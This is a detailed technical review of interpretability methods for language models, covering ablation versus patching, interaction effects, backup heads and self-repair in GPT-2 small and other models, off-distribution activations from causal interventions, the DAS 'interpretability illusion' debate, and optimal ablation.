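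A common way to show that a circuit matters is to remove it and measure how much performance falls. By that measure, this circuit accounts for about 130% of what all the heads contribute together. The figure can exceed 100% because the circuit's contribution depends on the state of the other heads.

The replacement values also affect the result. In Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which used mean ablation, removing everything outside the circuit caused a drop of only 0.46, compared with 1.44 here.

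The joint effect of noising any set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms. Many are presumably negligible, but ablating heads one at a time doesn't show which ones.

### One score or several

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction between components instead of trying to remove it. They argue that only a search over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for it fully, and that such a search is infeasible in current models. The drawback is that a score that depends on the state of everything else is much harder to use. With a single importance score per component, researchers can rank thousands of components, prune a graph automatically and compare methods on a benchmark.

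One compromise is to average the results of noising and denoising. This gives the Shapley value from game theory for a game with two players, the component and the bypass. An advantage is that the two shares always add up to the total effect. But in the table of logic gates, the component's share is 0.5 for OR, AND and the plain average, even though removing the component would do no damage under OR, all of it under AND and half of it under the average.

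*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) computes a single score for each path in another way, by averaging gradients as the input moves from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then compares these scores with the effects of patching each path in 3,001 contexts, which differ in which of the layer's other 127 neurons are also at their baseline values. Such a score can be a reasonable summary of the effects across contexts, but it doesn't show how much they vary, which someone planning a particular edit needs to know.

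One number is enough for some purposes. The NIE measures the effect of disabling a head in an otherwise normal model, so an engineer who intends to do that needs only the NIE. If the question is whether a head can supply the answer while everything else is corrupted, the engineer needs the PIE. Neither use requires removing the interaction. It is a mistake, however, to use one number for the other's purpose or to treat either as a fixed property of the head.

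Patching and ablation can disagree completely. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that in its simplified model there are cases where patching any single component reverses the decision but ablating any single component does not.

Reporting INT for each component also takes little compute. Noising or denoising already requires the clean run, the corrupted run and one patched run, so INT adds only one more patched run per component. For GPT-2 small's heads, that is 144 extra runs per prompt pair. Measuring interactions between specific heads takes more compute, since there are 10,296 possible pairs. Kadu and colleagues apply the same four-run contrast to the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, and note that a non-zero result doesn't identify the form of the interaction.

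Vaidyanathan and colleagues' stronger claim, that INT helps identify what a component does, has less support. They could interpret the values because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups by other means, and because those groups are unusually distinct. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions would be mixtures that are hard to interpret where functions are spread across many components. An INT near zero can also be ambiguous, because a component may work against one part of the bypass and with another, so the two interactions cancel.

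## Backup components that hide an ablation's effect

The three Name Mover heads write the answer in the IOI circuit, yet GPT-2 small does the task almost as well without them. A researcher who ablated all three and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter. The interaction effect (INT) shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but it doesn't show which components respond or how. Several arrangements can produce the same null result, and telling them apart takes different experiments.

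### Redundancy, overdetermination, preemption and compensation

Mueller explains the problem with another of Ned Hall's examples. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and it shatters. It would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause at a time suggests that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it, this is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and thereby keeps another from producing it.

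Both are forms of redundancy, meaning that more than one component can supply the same contribution. Compensation is a change in a later component's output that offsets part of the loss caused by an ablation. It doesn't require redundancy, because the later component may have been counteracting the ablated one.

A network with two components, A and B, shows the differences. A is 1 on the intact run, and ablating a component sets it to 0.

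| Arrangement | Output Y, intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: B = 1, and Y is 1 if A or B is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption: B = 1 − A, and Y = A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposition: B = −0.7A, and Y = A + B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under both overdetermination and preemption, ablating either component alone doesn't change the output, so a one-at-a-time search misses both components. The two arrangements produce the same outputs whether neither, either or both components are ablated, so a researcher has to look at B to tell them apart. B is already 1 on the intact run under overdetermination, but under preemption it is 0 on the intact run and rises to 1 when A is ablated.

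Mueller writes that under preemption a simple ablation would find A and miss B. That is true only if B replaces just part of A's contribution. If B is a perfect backup, as in the table, ablating A doesn't change the output, so the ablation misses A too. Wang and colleagues could find the Name Movers because path patching froze the other heads, so they couldn't compensate.

Suppose component A adds 1 to the output and component B responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating A lowers the output by only 0.3, because B's opposition disappears too. B could never produce the answer, so the two components are not redundant. This example comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), which calls B's behaviour erasure.

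Overdetermination can hide an ablation's effect even when it is only approximate. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which push a third component towards predicting country names. If either neuron alone can nearly saturate the third component, ablating one of them has little effect. The two neurons may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would show that they respond to different things.

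Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and each has a measurable effect. More recently, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported a partial overlap of this kind. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers its preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Ablating each MLP separately therefore reveals an effect but understates how much the pair matters.

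### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had found several heads of each type, so they knocked out all three Name Movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. With the Name Movers still knocked out, they repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits and called the top eight the Backup Name Movers.

On ordinary runs, four of the heads in this group behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mainly attend to "John". Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't literally take over the copying, because no Name Mover's output reaches them. They are in the same layer as Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so their output is exactly the same with or without the knockout.

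Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout on their own prompts, where it reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Ablating the Name Movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. The backups therefore protect the answer as a group, whatever each one does individually.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks that can cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

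McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They also ablated each layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how far that logit fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer can also damage the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller.

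In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the top answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The study's closest match between loss and response was at layer 23 of 32, where a regression on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs opposing the answer less, as in the third row of the table, and very little came from other attention layers growing in importance.

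### How Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair

Chinchilla's layers each contain many heads, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead, on ordinary text from the models' training data, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output with the one it produces on unrelated text removes nearly all of this direct effect, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

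They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and tested other models on similar text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, since most heads do little on most tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

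Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later component exists to respond. (In Pythia models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the last MLP doesn't see the last heads' output either.) What remains is the final normalisation, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, S falls to S′, and everything still in the stream counts for more:

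change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A small change in S is enough to hide part of an ablation's effect. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is close to the fall of 0.2 in the previous example, but without any other component compensating. The choice of ablation matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

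Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, but they are inconsistent about what it is a percentage of. They measured it as a share of the head's direct effect, after capping each token's value between 0 and 100%, but later describe it as a share of self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would contribute 0.15, or half the repair, under the first definition and 0.09 under the second. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate, and it's best read that way.

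MLP neurons accounted for another part of the self-repair. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that responded most made up for at least a tenth of one ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda examined more closely, the neurons that responded most usually opposed the correct token on the intact run and opposed it less after the ablation. Different prompts involved different neurons. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

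### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation does follow a simple rule. They think the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal, and that ablation only removes this opposition rather than switching anything on.

They studied models that judge statements true or false, in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons (the core) carry slightly more than half of the verdict. At a dose of 0 on their scale from +1 (the normal value) to −1 (the partner statement's value), the core favours neither verdict. For each dose they measured E, the amount by which a later component supports the verdict. They did this by swapping that component's value for the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the verdict weakened. They report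 that

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Components with a negative γ are called counterweights. Those with a positive γ pass the core's signal on and are called relays.

For true statements, one Mistral neuron has an own term and a γ of about −0.40 each. It contributes −0.80 on the intact run, so it works against the verdict, and −0.40 at dose 0. An ablation that happened to set the dose to 0 would show 0.40 of "repair", even though the neuron still works against the right answer.

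Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components and found that 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They fitted lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines at +0.5 and −0.5, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. If a component switched on at a threshold, its response would stay flat and then rise, so a roughly straight line is evidence against a sharp switch.

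This result is weaker evidence for the law itself. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues show that a quadratic curve predicts the responses at those doses better than the line does. The response levels off beyond −1, and the law fails there. The researchers also chose the components by whether their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They studied only one task at one token position, so 68 of 81 is not an estimate of how common such components are in general.

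Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results needn't conflict, because ablating a whole head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement reverses a signal without necessarily reducing the norm.

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small, with Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads taken from the IOI literature come late enough to receive the core's output, and seven of them follow the law, all with a negative γ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested most of the same heads differently, measuring each head's noising effect with the three Name Movers intact and again after ablating them.

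| Head | Group | γ | Effect, Name Movers intact | Effect, Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 | −1.25 | 0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.10 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.018 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.6 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
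| 10.1 | Backup, like a Name Mover | −0.004 (not significant) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.7 | Backup | out of reach | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 9.0 | Backup, like a Name Mover | out of reach | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The other three heads Ahmad and colleagues tested were Name Mover 10.0, Negative Name Mover 11.10, and 11.6. They label 11.6 a backup, although it isn't among the 26 heads of the published circuit.

The heads that respond most are 10.7, then 11.2, then 10.2 in both experiments, even though the experiments used different prompts and removed different sets of heads. Most of the heads called backups barely respond in either one. Four of the backups behave like Name Movers and should be the best substitutes, but only 10.6 gains noticeably, and the other three change by 0.02 or less. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit of the name, changes by 1.52, more than all eight backups combined (1.06). Much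 of the apparent backup in this circuit is therefore a suppressing head that suppresses less once its target is removed.

But a negative γ means only that a head's contribution grows as the core's signal weakens. A backup's contribution would grow too, so a negative γ doesn't establish that the head was opposing the answer. Whether the head opposes the answer on the intact run depends on own + γ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements show that heads 10.7 and 11.2 harm the answer on the intact run, so the account of a released opposition fits them. Head 10.2 already helps slightly on the intact run, and its help increases sixfold after the ablation. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but that label makes it sound like 10.7 when it behaves like a backup.

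When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups began copying names. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names without any intervention. These results suggest that the backups can copy names as the Name Movers do, but that something the network computes between the two groups suppresses them on IOI prompts, as in preemption. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the Name Movers leave a signal that the task is done.

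Compensation also came from several sources in a larger model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to the IOI answer. The other components and the final normalisation offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressor heads suppressing less, 0.51 from a net increase in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and the rest from normalisation.

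The 0.51 that Gupta and colleagues call the backup response is a net figure for everything outside the ablated heads and the identified suppressors. An MLP neuron that opposed the answer less after the ablation, like those that Rushing and Nanda found, would count towards it. The decomposition shows that suppressor heads can't explain all of the repair, but it doesn't show how much of the remainder comes from components that were idle before.

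The evidence that the response is gradual is fairly good, at least for the signals that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Their broader claim, that apparent compensation is the release of an existing opposition, holds for the largest single response in the IOI circuit but not for every response there.

### Reading a null ablation result

The dispute has practical consequences, because the two accounts imply different checks after an ablation that does nothing.

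If compensation comes from a standing coupling, the responsible components already affect the output on the intact run, and researchers can find them there. How much of an ablation's effect they hide depends on how far the ablation moves the head's output. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation pushed head 9.9 outside the range between its two paired values on 8% of prompt pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%. Null results for these two heads are therefore not comparable. Varying the size of the change and recording how later components respond would show whether a small effect is stable.

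If a dormant backup is responsible, measurements of individual components on the intact run may reveal nothing at all. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. A small example shows why. Let A, B and N all be 1, and let

Y = A + (1 − A) × B

N doesn't appear in the formula, so the network never uses it. While A is 1, the factor in front of B is 0, so B and N both have a gradient and an ablation effect of 0. Their activations are also the same. Once A is set to 0, ablating B lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating N still changes nothing.

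Gong and colleagues therefore rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the Name Movers are removed. They compare methods by the probability that a randomly chosen published backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. This probability was 0.94 for their method and at most 0.67 for standard scores from the intact model. It fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the Name Movers in particular. A backup can still rank highly when its effect grows very little, if the effects of most other heads don't grow at all, so the ranking is compatible with the small changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured.

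A quicker check is to compare a component's direct effect with the drop in output when it is ablated. If the direct effect is large and the drop is small, something is compensating. If both are small, the component is more likely to be unimportant, though it could still matter through later components that can get the same signal from another source.

It is less clear how often this leads researchers to drop a component from a circuit altogether. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a partly compensated component still stands out, and mainly borderline components are misclassified. This is reassuring for typical ablations, but not for the Name Movers, where backup components make up for almost all of the loss.

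Model size may also affect the risk. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than it lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had 0.38 of the loss at the output. One reason is that the smaller model has more suppression to release, about 25% of its normal logit difference compared with 5% in the larger model. On this evidence, a null result deserves more suspicion in GPT-2 small than in a large model. However, size alone is not a reliable guide, because Chinchilla 7B restored 70% of the loss, although that study ablated whole layers on a different task.

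### Why compensation is not confounding

Confounding requires a common cause. In the three-equation network, the signal U made the idle component A correlate with the output, and setting A by hand removed this misleading correlation. With compensation, setting A by hand causes the problem, because B changes in response to A. This makes B a mediator between A and the output.

The measured effect is also correct. In the opposition example, the network does lose only 0.3 when A is removed, but A contributes more than that when it is present. The usual remedies for confounding, such as comparing prompts with the same U, would not help, because the intact and ablated runs already use the same prompt. Holding B at its intact value isolates A's direct effect, which is 1.

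Confounding and compensation still lead to similar errors, because in both cases researchers treat a measurement that depends on two components as evidence about only one. Confounding typically leads them to attribute one component's effect to another that has none, while compensation more often leads them to miss an effect that a component does have.

It can be hard to tell from recordings whether a neuron that opposes the answer is responding to a head that supports it. Rushing and Nanda note that a third component could drive both, with no link between the head and the neuron. Ablating the head separates the cases, because the neuron's opposition weakens only if it was responding to the head.

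## Edited activations the network would not produce

A component that compensates for an ablation is responding to an input it may never receive on ordinary text. An off-distribution activation is an internal state that an edit creates but the network does not reach on ordinary input. The network still computes an output from it, so the measured effect of the edit is correct. But training adjusted the weights only for states that occurred during it, so later components may respond to other states in ways that play no part in normal behaviour.

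Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z − 5), and z never exceeds 3 on ordinary text. An edit that sets z to 10 makes the neuron output 5, which may change the network's answer. Even if it does, the network doesn't use this neuron to produce answers on ordinary text, because the neuron's output there is always 0.

### Swapping a single coordinate

Edits can create such states even when every number in them comes from a real activation, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a short proof. Let the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

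√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r. Both neurons have values that occur naturally, but the combination lies outside the disc.

The result extends to other shapes and any number of neurons. Suppose that swapping coordinates between activations in a set never produces a point outside the set. An experimenter can then start from one activation and patch in values from others, one coordinate at a time, and stay inside it. The set must therefore contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

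The theorem guarantees that at least one swap yields activations the network would not produce naturally, but it does not show that most swaps do. The same reasoning applies to whole attention heads, because a head's patched output may never occur alongside the current outputs of the other heads.

To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations for three methods:

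- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They tested it at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 contexts.
- An SAE replaces an activation with its reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural activations at one layer of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction or subspace along which patching produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. They compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones in a Llama-based model.

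They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. The SAE result covers only the reconstruction, before anyone edits a feature, so experimenters can avoid that part of the divergence by adding the reconstruction error back.

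### When divergence matters

Some divergence is harmless, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are invalid. If a later weight matrix W gives Wδ = 0 for some change δ, adding δ to the activation can't affect anything that receives the activation through W. Such changes make up the null space of W.

Divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a signal b, and b is usually large when another signal, a, is large. Patching in a small positive b while a stays large may create a combination the network would never produce on its own, but the output doesn't change.

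Divergence is more serious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, through three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to each B state should turn B into A.

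| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the expected answer, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would still count it as evidence about how the network recognises class A. The second edit works through unit 1, which the network does use to recognise class A.

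An edit may also look harmless on the tested prompts but change behaviour elsewhere, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They add a third class, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours it. The network switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75 with the first edited state, compared with 1.25 with natural states. If all the tested prompts have a signal below 0.75, the researcher will not notice the difference.

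Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim. Activity in unit 3 doesn't matter to someone who only wants to steer the network towards A, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally reaches A.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS learns. For each edit, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values the edit is meant to produce, and average them into a target h*. They then penalise the edited activation ĥ for differing from it:

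loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalises the edited activation's distance from the target, and the second rewards it for pointing in the same direction as the target. Together they form the counterfactual latent loss, which is added with an adjustable weight to the usual DAS loss. The DAS loss alone rewards only the expected output.

In the Llama-based model, small penalty weights reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, the share of edits that produced the expected output. A second version applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables. In a small classifier with ten artificial classes, this version replaced the usual loss entirely, and the earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%.

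Directions learned this way also worked better on classes that were not in their training data. Across 30 trained alignments, accuracy was lower where divergence was higher (R² = 0.73). But the alignments were not all trained with the same loss, and the choice of loss could affect both divergence and accuracy, so the regression alone doesn't show that reducing divergence improves accuracy.

The method needs natural examples with known values of every relevant variable, and Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts to get them for the Llama experiment. They also acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The average of natural states is also not necessarily a natural state. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units 0, so the network would assign it to class B.

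### The dormant-pathway illusion

DAS searches for any direction that gives the expected output when edited, so it may find one that works only because the edit creates activations the network would not produce itself. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three internal numbers shows how it arises. A feature of the prompt is either 1 or −1. Both c and t copy the feature, d is always 0, and the output is

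Y = t + 2d

The network's output depends on d and t but not on c. Because d never varies on ordinary prompts, only t changes the output there. A researcher studying a component that contains only c and d patches it along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from a prompt where c = 1 into one where c = −1.

The donor state (1, 0) has a projection of 1/√2 on this direction, and the recipient state (−1, 0) has −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, √2, times the direction:

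(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| Edit | c | d | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch t | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch c and d along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Patch c and d completely | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The patch along the diagonal reverses the output exactly as patching t does, even though it leaves t unchanged. The variation along the diagonal comes from c, which Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected direction because it has no effect on the output. The patch changes the output through d, which they call dormant because it doesn't naturally vary. Patching the whole component does nothing, so patching part of a component can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

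They prove that the patch is most effective when its direction is an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. If the patch direction is at an angle α from the disconnected direction, the patch changes the dormant part in proportion to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### Evidence from IOI and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers. They ran DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which lies between those heads and the Name Movers, and on the residual stream just after that layer. The two prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the names. To check for a disconnected part, they split each direction into its components in the null space and row space of the weights that read it. Those weights can transmit only the row-space component.

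| What they patched | Logit difference lost | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction works nearly as well without its null-space part. Makelov and colleagues found that, among the heads and MLPs, only the S-Inhibition Heads write to the residual-stream direction differently depending on the order of the names.

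Wang and colleagues did not alter the MLPs when they tested the published circuit, so this MLP's absence from the circuit is weak evidence that it is unimportant. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated the search in an MLP with random weights. They patched the random MLP and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had a larger effect than the original one, so a direction can work even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

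They expect the illusion to be common in MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons contain traces of the signal. It also has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so some combination of neurons can write almost any direction to the stream, including the one the later component reads. DAS can then find a direction that combines the trace with this output, even if the MLP does not normally use it.

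For factual recall, they patched between prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" in GPT-2 XL, training a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts. In many layers, patching along these directions changed the answer, but patching along only their row-space parts did not, and neither did patching the whole MLP activation.

Each such patch corresponds to a permanent edit that adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues found that the permanent edit and the patch led to nearly the same predictions. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that editing a fact can succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

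### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the geometry behind the effect is common, but reject the word "illusion". In their view, DAS reveals a fact about how the network represents information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published paper.

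Wu and colleagues argue that the null-space test also rejects correct directions. In the three-number network, the correct direction is t alone, which is (0, 0, 1). Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20% of the effect.

That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. The donor and recipient differ by (2, 0, 2), so the patch adds (0, 0.8, 0.4), and the output rises by 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vectors, but they expect rescaling to make the problem worse. The example also doesn't show that the test works, because with a single output, every direction that has any effect has a row-space component in the same direction and so passes.

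The criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction reverses the model's preference on only about 4% of prompts, which they interpret as finding nothing. They regularly see much higher figures, such as 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also object to measuring a patch's effect by the share of the logit difference it removes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference without changing the prediction.

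This last example is very different from the IOI case, where the average logit difference is about 3.3 and a loss of 46.7% is substantial. In response to the broader point, Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component should not be expected to reverse the answer, since four heads write the position signal. Wu and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. A direction in any single head of layer 8 reversed the preference on 0% of prompts, although the heads together carry much of the signal. A low reversal rate therefore doesn't show that the MLP direction is negligible.

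Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. A direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts only has to reproduce the donor's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows that DAS can produce a convincing patch in a layer that doesn't carry the fact, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with many training pairs and separate test pairs. Makelov and colleagues also say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

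Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got reversal rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. These measurements are not in dispute. The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. The MLP direction belongs in an explanation that aims to list every direction through which someone could control the output, but not in one that aims to show how GPT-2 small chooses a name on ordinary prompts, because the MLP hardly writes to the position signal until someone patches it.

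### How far each ablation strays

Ablation raises the same problem in a simpler form, because the experimenter has to replace the component's value with another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways the new value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

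A researcher who wants to know how much a component contributes usually wants to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson therefore replace the component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with a, original output)

The constant replacement that does the least damage on average is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No random replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because it amounts to a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do better than its best constant.

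| Replacement | How it can stray from natural states | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component may never output anything close to zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average may match no actual output | How much does the task depend on what varies between prompts? |
| Resample, random prompt | The value is natural but may contradict the rest of the network | What happens if the component responds to an unrelated prompt? |
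| Resample, matched prompt | The value is natural and contradicts less of the context | Does the chosen difference between the prompts matter? |
| Optimal | Nothing keeps the constant close to natural outputs | How well can the network do without the component's information about the prompt? |

On the IOI task, optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. By this measure, most of the damage from a typical zero ablation comes from inserting the zero rather than from removing information. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as resampling from a matched prompt, but this comparison is less clean because a matched prompt may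 carry some information about the original.

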